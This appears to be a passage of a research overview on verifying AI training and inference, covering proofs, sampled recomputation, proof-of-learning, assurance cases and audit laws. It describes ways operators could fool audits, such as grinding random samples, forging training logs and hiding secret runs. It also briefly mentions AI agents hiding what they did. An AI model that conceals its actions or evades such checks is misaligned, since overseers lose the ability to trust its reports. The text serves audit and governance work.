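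Proving time per token also falls sharply as the text gets longer, because much of the proving work is the same for a short text as for a long one. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the total proving time by only about 1.8. A proof for GPT-2 Small with 16 tokens took 104 seconds on 32 CPU threads, even though that model is about a hundredth the size of Llama-2-13B.

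A verifier who has the weights may not need a proof. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a transformer took 40.9 seconds and checking the proof took 0.21 seconds, but repeating the calculation took 0.09 seconds. Proofs are more useful when the weights are secret or the verifier has only a weak computer.

Most proofs describe an integer copy of the model instead of the floating-point model that providers serve. Lim and Yong compared the two versions of a model with 1.1 billion weights and found the same most probable token at only about 85% of 334,705 positions. A valid proof of the integer model's answer therefore would not show that the floating-point model would have given the same answer.

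### Proving a random sample

Lim and Yong reduce the computation required by combining proofs with random rechecking. Their system divided a calculation by Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and committed to the values passed between them. It then proved the first part, the last part and three random ones. Generating the proofs took 1,259 seconds, and checking them took 46.3 seconds.

If one of the other 161 parts is false, an audit that samples three of them has a 1.9% chance (3/161) of including it. The verifier would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 80 parts are false, one audit has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one.

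A dishonest provider is more likely to avoid detection if it derives the random sample itself by hashing its commitments. It can slightly alter a false value and hash again until the sample misses every false part. For GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so beating an audit with an 87.5% detection rate would take about eight attempts, or a tenth of a second. The verifier can prevent this by supplying the random numbers only after the provider has submitted its commitments.

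Song's system also proves random samples, but it checks the floating-point calculation that the server actually ran, within limits on rounding error. It uses 315 samples to withstand up to 2⁶⁴ attempts by the provider. At the default settings, it tolerates errors in just under half of the calculation. Song argues that this is enough because switching to a smaller model makes every part wrong. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much work to prove. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

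### Logs of a training run

Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning in 2021 to show that a trainer had produced a model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the log that the trainer submits as a series of checkpoints, the data used to reach each one, and extra information such as the optimizer's state. To save work, the verifier reruns only the stretches between checkpoints in which the weights changed most, and rejects the log if a result differs too much from the recorded one.

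A forger can exploit both the tolerance and the choice of stretches. Suppose a thief has a finished model in which one weight is 0.9 and claims to have trained it from 0.1. The thief could record 800 checkpoints, each raising the weight by 0.001, and declare a step size so small that an honest rerun hardly changes the weight. If the verifier tolerates differences of 0.002, every rerun passes, although the thief did no training. A forger who knows that the verifier checks only the stretches with the largest changes could train honestly on those and invent the rest.

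Researchers soon demonstrated practical attacks on proof-of-learning, including in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023). *PoLO* (2025) lists attacks including interpolation between checkpoints, false training paths and forged data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defenses. First, the trainer commits to a random seed before training starts. If the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, a forger can't work backwards from a finished model to a convenient starting point. Second, the verifier checks whether the model predicts recent training text better, as models temporarily do just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on a document that the log lists as just used, the trainer may have skipped that document.

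In their experiments, the method caught every attack then known against Proof-of-Learning. However, Arun and colleagues note that the method lacks rigorous guarantees, so a new attack might succeed. The memory test also works only for documents that the verifier has, so it can't search for secret training data that nobody has thought to test.

Later systems avoid replaying the training. *PoLO* hides a watermark in each checkpoint, derived from the previous one, and the verifier checks the watermarks and the model's accuracy. This rules out attacks on the replay, but the verifier no longer repeats any of the weight updates. *Training Witnesses* runs a separate prover program beside the trainer to record the training. The verifier doesn't have to trust either program, only a few hashing steps that take little compute.

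A full cryptographic proof of training would give a much stronger guarantee, but it is still impractical for large models. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited proof, in which the trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on those texts without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Despite the "proof of training" in the paper's title, the method does not show how the trainer obtained the weights, so a stolen model would also pass.

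### An honest run beside a secret one

Suppose a company trains a model exactly as declared and secretly trains a second one on other machines. None of the four approaches would find the second run:

- Random rechecking samples only the answers and training steps that the company has disclosed, and all of them are correct.
- In a dispute, both provers run the declared program and get the same result, so the referee has nothing to investigate.
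- A cryptographic proof covers only the computation it names. Song explains that the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did what. Lim and Yong likewise write that even proving every part would not show how much physical computation took place.
- A training log can be accurate and complete for the declared model without mentioning any other.

These methods can expose the second run only if it affects the declared one. For example, if the company started the declared run from weights it had trained in secret, those weights would not match the starting weights set by a committed random seed. If the runs stay separate, a verifier needs evidence about the company's machines, such as how many chips it has and how busy they were.

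## Combining the evidence for an outside auditor

An outside auditor has to combine signed records, rechecks and error logs that different teams produced for different purposes. The usual way to do this is to build an assurance case, which consists of a claim, an argument that divides it into subclaims, and evidence for each subclaim.

An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

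Most safety cases for a language model rely on tests of its behavior, so they need to include a smaller assurance case showing that customers are using the model the evaluators tested.

### One claim, five subclaims

The claim "the model served this week is the model that was evaluated, produced by the declared training run" is too vague by ISO's standard, because "the model" could mean the weights alone or the weights with their software and instructions. A checkable version might be: "From Monday to Sunday, at least 99.9% of replies sold under this name came from one weights file, running with the software and settings that the evaluators tested, and that file is the 8-bit conversion of the declared run's final checkpoint."

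| Subclaim | Evidence available today | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the declared data, code and settings led to the final checkpoint | Signed manifests, training logs, reruns of sampled steps | For a large run, nearly everything |
| Execution: chips and software calculated correctly | Checksums, comparisons between GPUs, rules learned from healthy runs | That the checks were on and the operator reported every alarm |
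| Conversion: the served file came from that checkpoint | A repeat of the conversion, with matching hashes | Nothing, if the auditor has both files and the program |
| Evaluation: the evaluators tested the served file with the same settings | Hash of the tested file, attestation of the test server | Which model answered, if evaluators had only ordinary customer access |
| Serving: this week's replies came from that file | Attestation, random rechecks | That the records cover every server and request |

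If all five subclaims are true and refer to the same files, the claim follows. Hashes can establish that the files are the same. The evidence is strongest for conversion, which an auditor can repeat with little compute. It is weakest for training, because reruns need the data and part of a cluster, and full cryptographic proofs are far too slow.

### Where evidence gets lost

The declared training run is rarely one program running from start to finish, because large jobs often restart. If a job fails at step 1,040 and restarts from a checkpoint saved at step 1,000, its log contains two versions of steps 1,001 to 1,040, and only the second led to the final weights. Engineers may also have changed the code during the restart. The auditor therefore needs a record of which versions of the steps and the code produced the final weights.

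Evaluators may have tested the model before it was converted, in which case the hash of the file they tested won't match the hash of the converted one. Even if they tested the right file, the instructions and settings around the model can change, as they did in Claude Code, and a hash of the weights wouldn't reveal that change.

Privacy limits the evidence an auditor can get during serving. The auditor needs users' prompts to recheck a random sample of replies, but a service such as Meta's Private Processing is designed to keep those prompts from the operator, so the operator can't hand them over. The auditor can send test requests instead. If the protected environment works, the operator can't read these either, which makes it harder for the operator to give them special treatment.

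### Are the pieces independent?

Suppose an auditor is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That leaves almost a one-in-four chance that the conclusion is false, even though each subclaim is fairly safe. If the subclaims are dependent, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 75% to 95%, so dependence can't lower it much below 77%.

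Independence matters much more when several checks support the same subclaim. Two checks that each miss 10% of substituted models will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% if both depend on the same source. A GPU's attestation report relies on the CPU's protected environment, so it is not independent of the CPU's own report. A hundred error reports from one monitoring system are no more reliable than that system. An auditor should therefore trace each piece of evidence to the machine, key or person it depends on before counting it as separate support.

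### Can the operator choose what to log?

A company could start several training runs and declare only the one with the cleanest records, or switch off a check whenever it raised inconvenient alarms. An auditor can make this harder by supplying the random seed and by requiring the company to register each job before it starts and to include in each log entry the hash of the previous one, so that deletions can be detected. These measures don't reveal jobs that the company never registered.

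OpenAI has proposed common safety standards that would take effect when models cross capability limits based partly on perplexity. It published its own models' perplexity over time, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. A proof of a model's loss like zkLLMPoT's could help verify such values if it could handle models as large as OpenAI's.

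### Work that nobody declared

Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) warns that if the boundary is too small, the safety argument leaves out some of the risks. An audit whose boundary is one declared training run would not cover any secret run.

On the declared machines, an auditor can look for unexplained computing time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

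6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

If 10,000 GPUs each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a declared training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations takes 17.4 days. If the company used the cluster for 30 days, it has to explain the other 12.6. But if each GPU managed only 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would take 23.1 days, and restarts and failed experiments could easily account for the remaining 6.9. An auditor can therefore use this method to detect only large gaps between the declared run and the cluster's total use.

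At a company with a million GPUs, a small gap in the evidence could be enough to hide a second training run. A run on the scale of Llama 3 405B would occupy 16,384 GPUs, or 1.6% of the total. If the company kept spares in the same proportion as Meta does at Prometheus, about 111,000 GPUs would be officially idle, and the auditor would have to check that they really were.

Even perfect accounts of the declared machines say nothing about a building that isn't on the list.

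### Checking rules on large training runs

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for governments that might enforce rules on AI training or check that another country is honoring an agreement. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that firmware on datacenter chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The owner would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how training produced the weights in a snapshot. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

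Comparing snapshots stored on the chips with the training records reduces the operator's control over the evidence, because a snapshot from a secret run would have no matching record. If the secret run used 1% of the tracked chips and left a usable snapshot on each, inspecting 300 chips at random would detect it about 95% of the time. This requires that the owner cannot alter the chips' firmware. The records also need a secure version of Proof-of-Learning, because researchers broke the early versions.

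RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. They include security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were fully independent, all six together would miss 1 in 64. The report concludes that countries could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

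*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technical advances. The two reports are compatible because a device that requires no new science can still take years to build and test against a determined opponent.

The main layers cover different gaps:

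| Layer | What it can reveal | How an operator might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | More chips than the operator declared | Smuggled chips, or false reports of broken ones |
| Network taps | Traffic typical of large-scale training | Training methods that communicate less |
| Sampled recomputation | False entries in a training or serving log | Leaving the work out of the log |
| Inspections | Undeclared machines at a known site | Using an unknown site |
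| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sites and projects missing from every record | Telling very few people |

Network taps work because large-scale training moves so much data. A set of 16-bit gradients for a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 GB. If inspectors limited the connection between groups of GPUs to 1 GB per second, exchanging one set would take at least 200 seconds, and doing so for 100,000 steps would take at least 231 days. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps would cut the communication time to 2.3 days, possibly with some loss of quality. A limit set for ordinary training might therefore not stop a run designed to get around it.

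Secrecy is a serious obstacle because an operator won't want a rival's device reading its weights or data, and inspectors won't trust a device that the operator built. The two sides could examine a simple device together and let it release only hashes or a yes-or-no answer. Encryption protects the operator's secrets, but it also stops a tap from reading the traffic. For recomputation, both sides could use a small cluster that neither controls alone. The time this takes depends on how much of the run they repeat. Repeating 0.1% of a 60-day run takes about an hour and a half on a cluster the same size as the original, plus the time to load checkpoints and data.

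Research in 2026 has made sampled recomputation more practical. Inspectors could use Cankaya's program to check some GPU results on an ordinary CPU, although a single forward pass of a small model involves far less computation than a training run across thousands of GPUs.

### What audits require now

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires them to publish a framework that covers subjects including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework requirements, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The auditor must have access to all necessary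 materials (DLA Piper, 2026). California and New York do not require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of the duties in these summaries requires developers to prove which training run produced a model or which model answered a customer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the closest one, which is to describe in the framework how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. An auditor could reasonably ask for hashes to check this. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. Checking compliance requires some way to tell whether the served model has changed.

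President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, in September 2026. Under the main commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The outside auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These commitments do not mention training records, weights or hardware. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor could examine the computation while another's looks only at policies.

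OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal to keep transcripts of AI agents' actions in write-once storage, to stop agents from hiding what they did and people from changing the transcripts by accident. This comes close to evidence about the computation, but write-once storage can't show that OpenAI saved every transcript, and a transcript doesn't show that the GPUs calculated the weight updates correctly.

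So none of the three, as these sources describe them, explicitly calls for evidence that the declared training or serving computation was the one that ran, and that it ran correctly.

### Auditors inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to some of its internal resources. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these can include checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. An auditor would need similar material to rerun part of a training job, but the announced assessments concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards.

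Apollo's terms also show that an auditor can have access without getting evidence that outsiders can use. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. "Attest" here means that the company vouches for a statement, not that a chip signs a report, so in an assurance case a finding that depends on this attestation would still rest on the operator's word. Apollo may at least tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest and how that limits its conclusions.

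Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making further AI development depend on auditors' judgments of safety cases. Westover writes that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so companies under pressure could continue dangerous development with auditors' approval. This objection applies less to the claim about the served model, because it is clear what would make that claim true. But confirming it would show only that the safety tests examined the right model.

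Several bodies could still add requirements about the computation. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organizations that audit large developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work on practices that could later inform formal standards, although the institute does not seek to make them mandatory.
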